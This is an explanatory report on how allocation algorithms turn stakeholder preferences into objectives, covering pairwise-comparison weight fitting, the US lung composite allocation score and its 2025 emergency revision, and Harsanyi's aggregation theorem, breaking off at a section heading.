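# Whose preferences should an AI allocation system optimise? Turning stakeholder input into an objective

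## What an allocation objective is and how stakeholder answers become one

An allocation system is a procedure for deciding who receives a scarce good that society controls and does not sell, such as donor organs, shelter beds, places in popular public schools or surplus food. Software now makes or recommends many of these decisions. It needs an objective, a formula that scores every possible decision or outcome, so that it can search for the one with the highest score. Computer scientists, economists and political philosophers have all proposed sources for that formula.

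Suppose a supermarket has forty boxes of food close to their expiry date to send to one of two charities. Charity X serves a poor neighbourhood across town, while charity Y is nearby, in a better-off area. On scales from 0 to 1, X has a poverty level of 0.6 and a distance of 0.5, and Y has a poverty level of 0.2 and a distance of 0.1. Even if these figures are accurate, they do not rank the charities, because X serves a poorer area but Y is closer. Someone has to decide how much poverty counts relative to distance. Here the charities differ by 0.4 on both measures, so the choice depends on which measure the objective weights more heavily. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, faces this conflict daily. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out in *WeBuildAI* that sending food to the nearest recipient reduces driving for its volunteers but favours wealthier areas, where donors are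 often located.

### Objectives, preferences and utility functions

*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which the system's designer chooses the objective and participants report only how much they value the items on offer. Participants have no way to say, for example, that they would like the whole distribution to be more equal.

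People who agree to "maximise welfare" still have to choose an allocation principle. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes from the political theorist Jon Elster three principles that institutions use: give to those in greatest need, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who will gain the most. Suppose there is one treatment and three patients, whose welfare on a ten-point scale would rise from 1 to 4, from 3 to 8, and from 7 to 9. The first patient has the greatest need, the second would gain the most, and the third would be best off afterwards. Better medical predictions would not settle which principle to use, since the predictions in this example are already exact.

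An allocation objective could be based on people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". On this view, a preference is a fact about the person and is distinct from the claim that X is better than Y.

A utility function gives each option a score, with higher scores for the options a person prefers. If the function is ordinal, only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 0.7 and 0.3 mean the same as 7 and 1. In a cardinal function, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. As on a temperature scale, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but one interval can still be twice another. Ordinal utility is enough to rank options for one person, but adding up several people's utilities requires cardinal utility and a common unit. The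 need for a common unit creates problems discussed later in this report.

Scoring options with numbers treats people's preferences as complete and consistent, which they may not be. Any two scores can be compared, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cannot say whether it would be worse for the pyramids at Giza to be destroyed or for the giant panda to go extinct. It also shows how someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison. A utility function fitted to such a person's answers will still rank every option consistently.

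### Five choices that every method makes

Any method for turning stakeholders' answers into an objective requires five decisions. A stakeholder here is anyone who affects or is affected by the allocation, which can include recipients, donors, staff, professionals and taxpayers.

The organisers first decide whom to ask. For the food-donation algorithm, Lee and colleagues recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's own staff. For heart transplants, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, surveyed 26 members of academic communities. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, regard how much weight each stakeholder group gets as a separate decision that should itself be made democratically.

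Questions also differ in their subject. A decision-level question concerns a single choice, such as which of two patients should get an organ. An outcome-level question concerns what the whole system achieves. Zilberstein and colleagues asked outcome-level questions. On one screen of their survey, the system under option A gains 9.7 life years per donor heart, and 53.5% of patients still waiting survive the year. Under option B, those figures rise to 10.4 years and 67.4%, but the transplant rate among socio-economically disadvantaged patients falls from 62.6% to 57.2%. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call". *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) likewise surveyed online workers about whole policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients rather than individual cases.

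Zilberstein and colleagues argue that decision-level questions confuse means with ends. Someone who says that the sicker of two patients should go first has endorsed a rule without seeing how many people would live or die under it. Answers to outcome-level questions, however, are usable only if someone can predict what results a given rule would produce. For heart allocation, that required a simulator run on historical transplant records.

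The remaining choices are more technical. One is how to convert answers into a utility function. Participants can write down weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature or outcome counts, or a program can infer the weights from participants' comparisons. Lee and colleagues offered both methods and let each participant pick the resulting model that fitted best.

Someone also has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that combines many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs into collective outputs (List 2013, *Social choice theory*). Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, distinguish three approaches in current work. A designer can pool everybody's answers and fit one model to them, fit one model per person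 and have the models vote on each case, or fit one model per person and merge the models, usually by averaging their weights.

The last step is to give the resulting utility function to the optimiser. In the simplest arrangement, the optimiser scores each candidate and sorts them by score, so the function alone determines the order of the queue. With an outcome-level objective, it instead searches possible allocation policies for the one whose overall results score highest, and the resulting rule for individual patients may look nothing like the questions people answered. What people's answers determine can also be much more limited. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a kidney-exchange proposal in which learned weights only break ties between plans that already match the largest possible number of patients. At 412 Food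 Rescue, the program gives a human dispatcher a ranked list of recommendations.

### How comparisons become weights

Most of the methods compared in the following sections rely on pairwise comparisons, questions that show two options and ask which is better. Most also assume a linear utility function, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

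Suppose one stakeholder gives poverty a weight of 2 and distance a weight of −1. Charity X then scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, and charity Y scores 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so this stakeholder favours X. The weights can only be interpreted relative to the scales of the features. If distance were measured in miles instead of on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of −1 would be a far heavier penalty.

Real applications have more features. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) lists eight used in the food-donation models, including travel time, poverty rate, median income and access to food. The linear form allows some flexibility because the features can be anything, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. For example, a designer who thinks poverty matters much more above some threshold can add "above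 the threshold" as a feature.

The main reason for assuming linear utility functions is practical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only requirement is that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome even for two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With linear functions and six objectives, their participants needed to answer about 40 questions each. Each participant then answered ten more, and the fitted function predicted 75.8% of those answers. For the 13 participants who had explained their reasoning in writing, it predicted 82.3%, while language models that read the explanations reached 79.2% at best. The sample is small and academic, so this is weak evidence for linearity, but nothing in it suggests that people were applying a more complex rule that the weights missed.

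People do not answer with perfect consistency, and so a model needs an account of error. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927, now called the random utility model. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) summarises the idea: the further one option's utility lies above the other's, the more reliably the person picks it. In the version named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability of choosing x over y is

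P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x − w·y)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. For the two charities that difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60 that the stakeholder with weights 2 and −1 would choose X. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.50.

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat Bradley–Terry as one of a family of models that use an S-shaped curve to convert the difference in utility into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve. With the variances that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, a difference of 0.4 gives 66% under the normal curve instead of 60% under the logistic. The choice of curve matters little. The normal curve is steeper in these units, so fitting it to the same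 answers yields somewhat smaller weights and nearly the same predictions.

In practice nobody knows the weights beforehand, so a program fits them to the recorded answers. It tries candidate weights, calculates how probable each set makes those answers, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. (Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Programs usually minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, which gives the same weights.) Suppose the stakeholder picks X. Weights of 2 and −1 give that answer a probability of 60%, and weights of 1 and −2 give it 40%, so the answer is mild evidence for the first pair. One answer barely narrows the range of plausible weights, but a few dozen can narrow it considerably.

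How much the answers narrow down the weights depends on the questions. If the same person answers the X-or-Y question ten times and chooses X six times, the best fit makes the weight on poverty larger than the penalty on distance by about 1. These answers cannot determine the individual weights, because 2 and −1 fit as well as 10 and −9. Only a pair of charities with different gaps in poverty and distance would separate those candidates. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that when the researcher does not control which pairs people compare, there are many cases in which no reasonable number of answers recovers the weights, even if every answer is free of error. When the researcher can choose each question, efficient recovery is possible, with or without error in the answers. This is why several of the methods choose each question based on the previous replies.

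Fitted weights are also easy to over-interpret. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, this does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a utility difference of about 2.2, which doesn't determine the ratio between the two utilities. The overall size of the weights also doesn't measure how much a person cares. Multiplying the weights 2 and −1 by ten leaves the ranking of the charities unchanged but raises the predicted chance of choosing X from 60% to 98%. Large weights may therefore reflect strong views or merely careful answers.

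That ambiguity becomes serious when a designer averages weights across people. Suppose a second stakeholder has weights of 0.2 on poverty and −1 on distance. The plain average of the two people's weights is 1.1 and −1, and X wins narrowly. If the designer first rescales each person's weights so that their sizes add up to 1, giving both people equal say, the average becomes roughly 0.42 and −0.58. The food then goes to Y, although neither stakeholder has changed an answer. Zilberstein and colleagues use rescaled weights, which is a sensible convention but still a decision about how much each person counts.

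The model itself may also be wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that real comparisons need not have the structure that Bradley–Terry assumes. For example, if a person usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three tendencies.

### Five positions on where the objective should come from

- Officials can set the weights themselves after consulting the public, as in the composite allocation score that the United States uses for lungs, a weighted sum of patient attributes that sets a patient's place in the queue.
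- A designer can learn a separate utility function for each stakeholder, average the functions, and have an optimiser maximise the average.
- In virtual democracy, a program learns a model of each participant and the models vote on every new decision, which is how the food-donation project worked.
- A pooled model represents society's values with a single set of weights, fitted to many people's answers together.
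- The last position is that stated preferences should not serve as the objective at all: Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue from the case of school assignment that optimising for the satisfaction of individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice.

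## Officials set the weights after consulting the public

The best argument for letting officials set the weights is that they can be held accountable for them. A public body has legal duties, can pay for simulations before it chooses the weights, and can change them if patients do badly. Survey respondents have no such duties and usually never learn what their answers led to. On this view, officials should ask people what they value and why, treat the replies as advice, and then decide.

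Organ transplantation in the United States comes close to this arrangement. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the allocation rules. A specialist committee for each organ makes proposals, and a board votes on them. A federal regulation called the Final Rule has required equitable allocation since 2000, as Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, can intervene when the rules fail. A directive from HRSA (2025) cites the provision under which the health secretary may order the network to revise a policy.

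### From zones to a composite score

Until 2023 the lung rules sorted candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 ordered classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. Medical need affected a candidate's rank only within a class. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A candidate 251 nautical miles away with a lung allocation score of 90 out of 100, and so probably in great danger, could rank below a candidate within 250 nautical miles who had a score of 30.

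In what the network calls "continuous distribution", a composite allocation score replaces such classes. For each attribute, a rating scale converts the facts about a patient into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights apply to these ratings.

The lung version took effect in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists its weights, which add up to 100 points. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant carried 25 points each. Being under 18 carried 20, biological barriers to finding a match (blood type, antibodies and height) carried 15, and having donated an organ carried 5. The last 10 went to placement efficiency, meaning how cheaply and easily the lungs can reach the patient.

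Suppose a distant candidate earns 36 points on the medical, biological and access attributes, and an efficiency rating of 0.2 adds 2 more. A nearby candidate earns 28 points on the same attributes, and an efficiency rating of 0.9 adds 9. The distant candidate gets the first offer, with 38 points to 37. Under the old zones, the nearby candidate could have come first no matter how much greater the distant candidate's need was.

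### How the analytic hierarchy process produces weights

The network consulted people about the weights using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the operations researcher Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time and state how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). Six attributes require 15 comparisons, and eight require 28. Because participants compare patients' attributes, one could object that they are being consulted about means rather than ends.

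Take three attributes. One participant considers urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, survival three times as important as efficiency, and urgency four times as important as efficiency. These answers fill a comparison matrix, in which each entry gives the importance of the row relative to the column:

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
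| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The answers are slightly inconsistent, because two times three is six and the participant said four. AHP therefore needs a rule for deriving one set of weights from them. If the answers were consistent, every entry in the matrix would be the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the matrix by the list of weights would return the same list three times as large. With inconsistent answers, no weights reproduce every ratio, but there is still one list of positive weights that the multiplication rescales without changing the proportions. AHP uses this list, called the matrix's principal eigenvector, as the weights.

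Repeated multiplication is enough to find the weights. Starting from equal weights, the first multiplication gives 54% for urgency, 34% for survival and 12% for efficiency, once the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The second gives 56%, 32% and 12%, and further rounds barely change these figures.

The factor by which the multiplication enlarges the final list, written λ, is 3.018 here. It would be exactly 3 if the answers were consistent. Saaty's check turns the excess into an index, where n is the number of attributes:

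(λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.018 − 3) / 2 = 0.009

Dividing this by the average index for randomly filled matrices, about 0.58 for three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016, well below the customary limit of 0.10. If the same person had called efficiency twice as important as urgency, the ratio would have been 0.63. The eigenvector would still have given weights of 33%, 38% and 29%, but the organisers would have had good reason to ask the participant again.

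People whose answers are consistent enough to pass the check may still understand the question differently from one another. "How important is distance?", for example, has no clear answer unless people know whether the distance is 20 miles or 2,000. The organisers of a later exercise on kidneys had this problem. They described each attribute through a patient, such as "a very nearby candidate". Four days after opening the exercise, they amended that description to make clear that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a long flight.

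### What the old lung rules valued

Before setting new weights, the network wanted to know what weights its existing rules implied. Stewart and colleagues took 6,466 rankings that the rules had produced for adult donors' lungs in 2018 and fitted a linear score to them, using a type of logistic model that researchers apply to human choices. In the fitted score, each point of the lung allocation score added 0.040 and each nautical mile subtracted 0.007, so being 143 nautical miles closer was worth as much as 25 points of medical priority. The score reproduced the real rankings fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

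OPTN (2020) reported that, on this analysis, current policy placed 81% of its weight on placement efficiency. The arithmetic is right. Stewart and colleagues measured each attribute's importance as its coefficient times the gap between its highest and lowest values in the data. The results were 30.9 for distance, 3.8 for medical priority, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age, so distance accounts for 30.9 out of 38.4.

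But the 81% figure depends on the most remote candidate in the data, who was 4,415 nautical miles from the donor. If the distances had gone up only to 1,000 miles, the same coefficients would have given distance about 48%. Stewart and colleagues also acknowledge that the linear penalty misrepresents the old rules, under which distance counted for nothing within a zone and outranked any difference in need between zones. They add that policymakers may not have intended the inferred values. The zones alone show that proximity dominated the old rules, but 81% is a poor measure of how much.

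The same calculation gives candidate age 4%. The network's staff compared this with much larger figures from the consultation, as if all of them measured priority for the young. But in the model for adult donors, being under 12 *lowered* a candidate's rank, so people who wanted to favour children were asking to reverse the old rule for adult donors' lungs.

### The lung consultation of 2020

The community exercise ran from 4 August to 1 October 2020, and nearly 200 people took part. According to OPTN, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, including relatives and donors. Another 9% worked for organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals, and 5% were members of the general public. Of the 57 people in the patient category, 67% were transplant recipients or their relatives. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting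 for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join.

Most groups put paediatric age and post-transplant survival near the top and placement efficiency near the bottom. Procurement professionals instead ranked prior living donors first and biological matching last, and gave efficiency more weight than other groups did. The network's staff suggested that these rankings reflected the professionals' work, since kidney policy already favours prior donors, and testing for hard-to-match patients can require sending samples across the country.

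The Lung Committee had also done the exercise. It agreed with the community that the old rules gave far too much weight to distance, but they disagreed about how to weigh urgency against survival after the transplant. Of the weight given to those two attributes, the committee put about 75% on urgency and 25% on survival. The old lung allocation score had split it 67% to 33%. Every group in the community gave survival at least 44%, and several divided the weight about equally.

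| | Old rules, as inferred | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score in force from 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Candidate age | 4% (against under-12s) | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Post-transplant survival, as a share of survival and urgency together | 33% | 25% | 44% or more in every group | 50% |

The weights that took effect in 2023 were thus closer to the community's position on the main disagreement. The consultation may not have caused this, because the committee did not simply copy the numbers. Staff asked members to read the participants' comments, compare their own answers with other people's, and be ready to argue for views they did not hold. Members could enter any set of weights into a program and see how the order of candidates changed. The committee was then due to repeat the exercise and choose several sets of weights for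 simulation.

Those simulations supplied information that no participant had. Slides by the committee's chair in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) report that an efficiency weight of 10% produced the least variation in transplant rates between regions. Simulated deaths rose with the efficiency weight, and more steeply above 10%. This is the strongest case for letting officials set the weights, because people said roughly what they valued, experts worked out what various weights would do, and the final choice was consistent with both.

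*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first national and multicentre analyses, found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list after the switch, but inequities in access remained.

### The emergency change of 2025

A ranking only matters if procurement organisations follow it, and after 2023 they increasingly skipped down the list to hospitals that would take a lung quickly, a practice called allocation out of sequence. A HRSA representative told the Lung Committee on 17 November 2025 that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). Broader sharing had put more hospitals near the top of each list, and each one gets time to respond. One committee member estimated that going through the first 20 places on a list could take at least 11 hours.

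HRSA wanted the score to favour nearby candidates more. Its representative argued that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 policy had changed allocation most, while the West had seen little change. Committee members replied that nobody had shown what caused the decline, and that compliance had improved over the previous two months without any new policy.

The committee had simulations of several options. The option with the mildest effect on children raised the efficiency weight to 15% and used a steeper distance scale. Lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places would fall from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, within the simulation's margin of error. The shortest candidates, who already have lower transplant rates and are disproportionately women, might lose a little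 more access.

Twelve committee members voted to monitor the trend without changing anything. When asked what they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine picked the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to its minutes, which include the committee's objections (OPTN, 2025). In later minutes, the network's executive committee described the change as a response to a directive from HRSA (OPTN, 2026).

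To make room for the extra five points, the board cut every other weight to 85/90 of its previous value. Waiting-list survival fell from 25 points to 23.6 and priority for children from 20 to 18.9. Changes this small can reverse the order of two candidates. Even if their ratings stay the same, the distant candidate in the earlier example now has 34 + 3 = 37 points and the nearby one has 26.4 + 13.5 = 39.9. The lungs therefore go to the nearby candidate, who has the weaker claim on every ground except convenience.

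HRSA's position deserves more sympathy than patients gave it. Its representative said that a fifth of all organs had been allocated out of sequence the year before. Carefully chosen weights do not determine who gets those organs, and a patient who is skipped has no published reason to contest. The representative also said the practice was increasing the network's legal costs. But the network concedes in its summary of the new policy that the policy "will not completely alleviate" the problem. A representative of the registry that runs the simulations warned the committee that the policy could even make the problem worse, because hospitals would try to compensate for the reduced access of their short or blood type O patients.

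Notes from OPTN (2025) show that the same committee had already met in October 2025 to plan how to improve access to transplants for candidates with type O blood. In the November simulations, these candidates' transplant rate changed little at an efficiency weight of 15%. But according to RT Magazine, researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that policies emphasising distance push hard-to-match candidates, including those with type O blood, further down the order. Both findings can be true, because candidates can move down the order without much change in their group's overall transplant rate.

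The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), backed by seventeen other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and the network in February. It objected that the board had acted without clear public communication and against its own experts, and asked when the public would have a say. The emergency procedure allowed the network to make the change first and consult the public within six months. The new weights were in force by HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026), and the comment period closed on 3 July.

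Many individual comments repeat a template letter, so their number is weak evidence of wider opinion. The organisations' comments are more informative. The University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme feared that more patients who are hard to match would die. LifeLink of Georgia, a procurement organisation, accepted the board's right to decide but wanted it to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation. That criticism carries some extra weight because procurement staff were the group keenest on efficiency in 2020.

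The episode supports the argument that officials can be held accountable. The decision-makers were identifiable and their votes were recorded, so a patient can find out who moved the five points. The emergency weights also lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. But correcting mistakes is harder than the case for officials assumes. HRSA expected useful data within about two months, while the registry's representative pointed out that waiting-list deaths are so rare that a real increase could go undetected for much longer, especially in small groups such as very short candidates.

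### Kidneys, livers and hearts

The network had planned to extend the composite score to the other organs. It ran an AHP exercise for kidneys with 431 participants between January and March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% were from the general public or "other". Participants compared eight attributes. Medical urgency, represented by a patient who could no longer receive dialysis, came first on average across the groups, and placement efficiency came last.

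Larkin warns the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey" and that the unweighted totals over-represent hospital professionals. A second set of totals gives each of six groups equal weight. This removes the professionals' advantage but gives the general public, about four people or 1% of participants, as much weight as some 280 hospital professionals. Neither set of totals has a good claim to represent the public. Larkin's advice to read the ratings alongside participants' comments makes more sense. Some participants used their comments to challenge the question itself, including one who was asked to weigh urgency against proximity and proposed fixing the transport instead.

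According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, the kidney and pancreas committees had chosen attributes, developed rating scales and made a first request for simulations. Then the problems with lungs stopped the programme. In an August 2025 memo, HRSA (2025) asked for monitoring and safeguards before the next organ, such as the heart, moved to a composite score. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* announced a pause on all new policy work on continuous distribution, which will last until the network has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

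HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) does not mention a restart. Kidneys, livers and hearts therefore remain under their older allocation systems, and only the lung score, of these projects, has reached patients.

### When experts build in an aim that nobody debated

The public can correct only the choices that officials put to it, and many value judgments enter an allocation score earlier, as technical decisions. Dale and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on American organ scores and found that the scores pursue different aims without a common justification. The liver score ranks patients by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. One of the kidney scores predicts how long patients will live after a transplant, and the system uses it to match the best kidneys with the recipients likely to live longest. No one asked patients to choose between these principles, though there may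 be good medical reasons for treating the organs differently.

The liver score also shows how an aim can go wrong unnoticed. It relies partly on creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made them look healthier than equally ill men and lowered their chance of a transplant. A 2023 revision added 1.33 points for female candidates, among other changes. Dale and colleagues cite an estimate that the revised score prevents at least 20 waiting-list deaths a year. Nobody had intended to favour men, and asking people how much "urgency" matters would not have revealed that the score did so. It took experts to find the fault and an official body to correct it, which counts in favour of officials, even though experts had built the fault in.

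A British case is harder to attribute to measurement error. Since 2018 the United Kingdom's national scheme for offering livers has used a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each patient would live with the offered liver than without it. The score counts survival only over the next five years, so it does not favour the young in the way that maximising life years gained might be expected to.

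A 30-year-old might live 2 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 62-year-old might live 8 months without one and 12 years with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 33 years and the older one about 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 3 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient gets priority. The real score uses survival probabilities and many medical variables, but the cut-off works the same way.

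Livers did move from younger to older recipients after the scheme began. Its defenders reply, with some force, that fewer patients died while waiting. Someone could defend the five-year limit on the grounds that an older patient who would otherwise die within months has a strong claim to go first, and that predictions become less reliable the further ahead they look. But for a patient who receives a liver in 2026, the limit counts only the life years gained before 2031, and a person asked to endorse "life years gained" as the objective has not agreed to ignore the later years.

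Similar confusion may have affected the American lung consultation. Participants in 2020 compared "post-transplant survival" with urgency. At the meeting that reviewed the results, an attendee suggested that they might have been thinking of long-term survival, whereas the planned score would count only one year of survival. That could explain part of the gap between the community and the committee. The score that took effect counts five years. A 25% weight on survival means something different for each time horizon, so officials who consult on the weights need to consult on the horizon too.

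## Average the utility functions learned from each stakeholder

Officials who set weights on patient attributes have to guess what those weights will achieve, or simulate the results afterwards. A designer could instead learn how each stakeholder values the results of a whole allocation system, average those valuations into one objective, and use an optimiser to find the rule that scores highest on it. Officials would then not have to set the weights by hand, such as how many points a patient gets for being nearby.

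Utilitarians combine people's interests by adding or averaging them. For a long time they had little to say about why anyone should use these methods rather than others. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument, now known as the aggregation theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices under risk, so it needs utilities that cover gambles. The utility of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose we set the utility of death at 0 and that of full recovery at 1 for a patient with kidney failure. If the patient considers life on dialysis exactly as good as an 80% chance of recovery and a 20% chance of death, then dialysis has a utility of 0.8. Economists call these von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They exist only if the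 patient's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the patient must be able to rank any two gambles, rank them consistently, keep the same ranking when both gambles are given the same added chance of a third outcome, and not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

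- Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms.
- Society's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If gamble A is at least as good as gamble B for everyone, society ranks A at least as high. If A is also better for someone, society ranks A higher. (This is a Pareto condition.)

It follows that society's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

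None of the premises mentions addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where it comes from with a proof for two people, which also works for patients. Suppose Ana and Ben will each die without treatment, and give the outcome in which both die a social utility of 0. Under the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get dialysis or both die. Under the second, it decides which one of them gets dialysis while the other dies. Each of them has a 50% chance of dialysis either way, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the Pareto condition makes society indifferent too. Since society's utility for a gamble is an average,

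½W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½W(Ana only) + ½W(Ben only)

and therefore W(both) = W(Ana only) + W(Ben only). The Pareto condition also ties each term to that person's own scale. If nothing changes for Ben, society has to agree with Ana that dialysis is as good as an 80% chance of recovery. W(Ana only) is thus 0.8 times the social utility of Ana recovering while Ben dies, and that last number is Ana's weight, a₁.

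The same coin tosses show which premise an egalitarian would reject. The first gamble leaves Ana and Ben equal however the coin lands, while the second guarantees that one lives and one dies. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself can prefer the first, even though neither Ana nor Ben does. The economist Peter Diamond objected to another premise in 1967. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to one organ and society is indifferent about who gets it, the axioms imply that a fair coin toss is no better than giving it to Ana, but many people think the toss is fairer. A utilitarian can answer the egalitarian by asking why society should prefer a gamble that is better for nobody. I find it harder to see a good answer to Diamond, at least for a public body that has to justify itself to the patient who loses.

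The theorem's three premises don't determine the size of the weights or put people's utilities on a common scale. Ana's weight could be ten times Ben's. Her utilities could also run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, and dividing her weight by ten would leave every decision unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has made the two scales comparable. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that equal treatment follows if we add the principle that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But applying that principle requires knowing when Ana and Ben are at the same level.

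Harsanyi thought such comparisons were unavoidable, writing in the 1955 article that a rational and impartial person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". He was right in the sense that whoever gives the organ to Ana has in effect ranked her claim above Ben's. Every allocation therefore implies some weights, but this doesn't establish which weights are right.

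### Sen's objection

Suppose a person's utility for extra years of life is the square root of the number of years. This person prefers 5 years for certain (utility 2.2) to a 50% chance of 10 years and a 50% chance of none (expected utility 1.6). If two such people each get 5 years, their utilities add up to 4.5. If one gets 10 years and the other none, they add up to 3.2. Both splits total 10 years, and Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal one only because these people dislike risk.

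The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities of this kind describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well off they are. In a passage that Greaves quotes, Sen wrote that there is "no obligation to talk about V-values [von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities] only" when discussing welfare. If welfare is something else, the theorem has not shown that society should maximise total welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have society maximise a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which amounted to a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

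Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp the objection but had no need to answer it. On this account, "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory, so the new utilities had nothing definite to misrepresent. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a formal reply instead. It starts with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up people's well-being. If this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, then the well-being numbers must themselves be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who accepts the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of the same numbers, though the weights can differ from person to person.

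If a designer learns utilities from gambles, the participants' attitudes to risk become part of the objective. Other questions may give different numbers for the same people. Harsanyi's reply does not help the designer choose which questions to ask, because that choice comes before there are any utilities to add up.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) also emphasise that the theorem does not extend well from gambles with given probabilities to Leonard Savage's framework, in which people form their own probabilities. People who disagree about the facts can favour the same policy for incompatible reasons, and it is unclear why society should defer to that kind of agreement. One remedy is to tell participants what each option would achieve and ask only which result is better, so that their answers don't depend on their own predictions.

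### Why ask about outcomes instead of patients?

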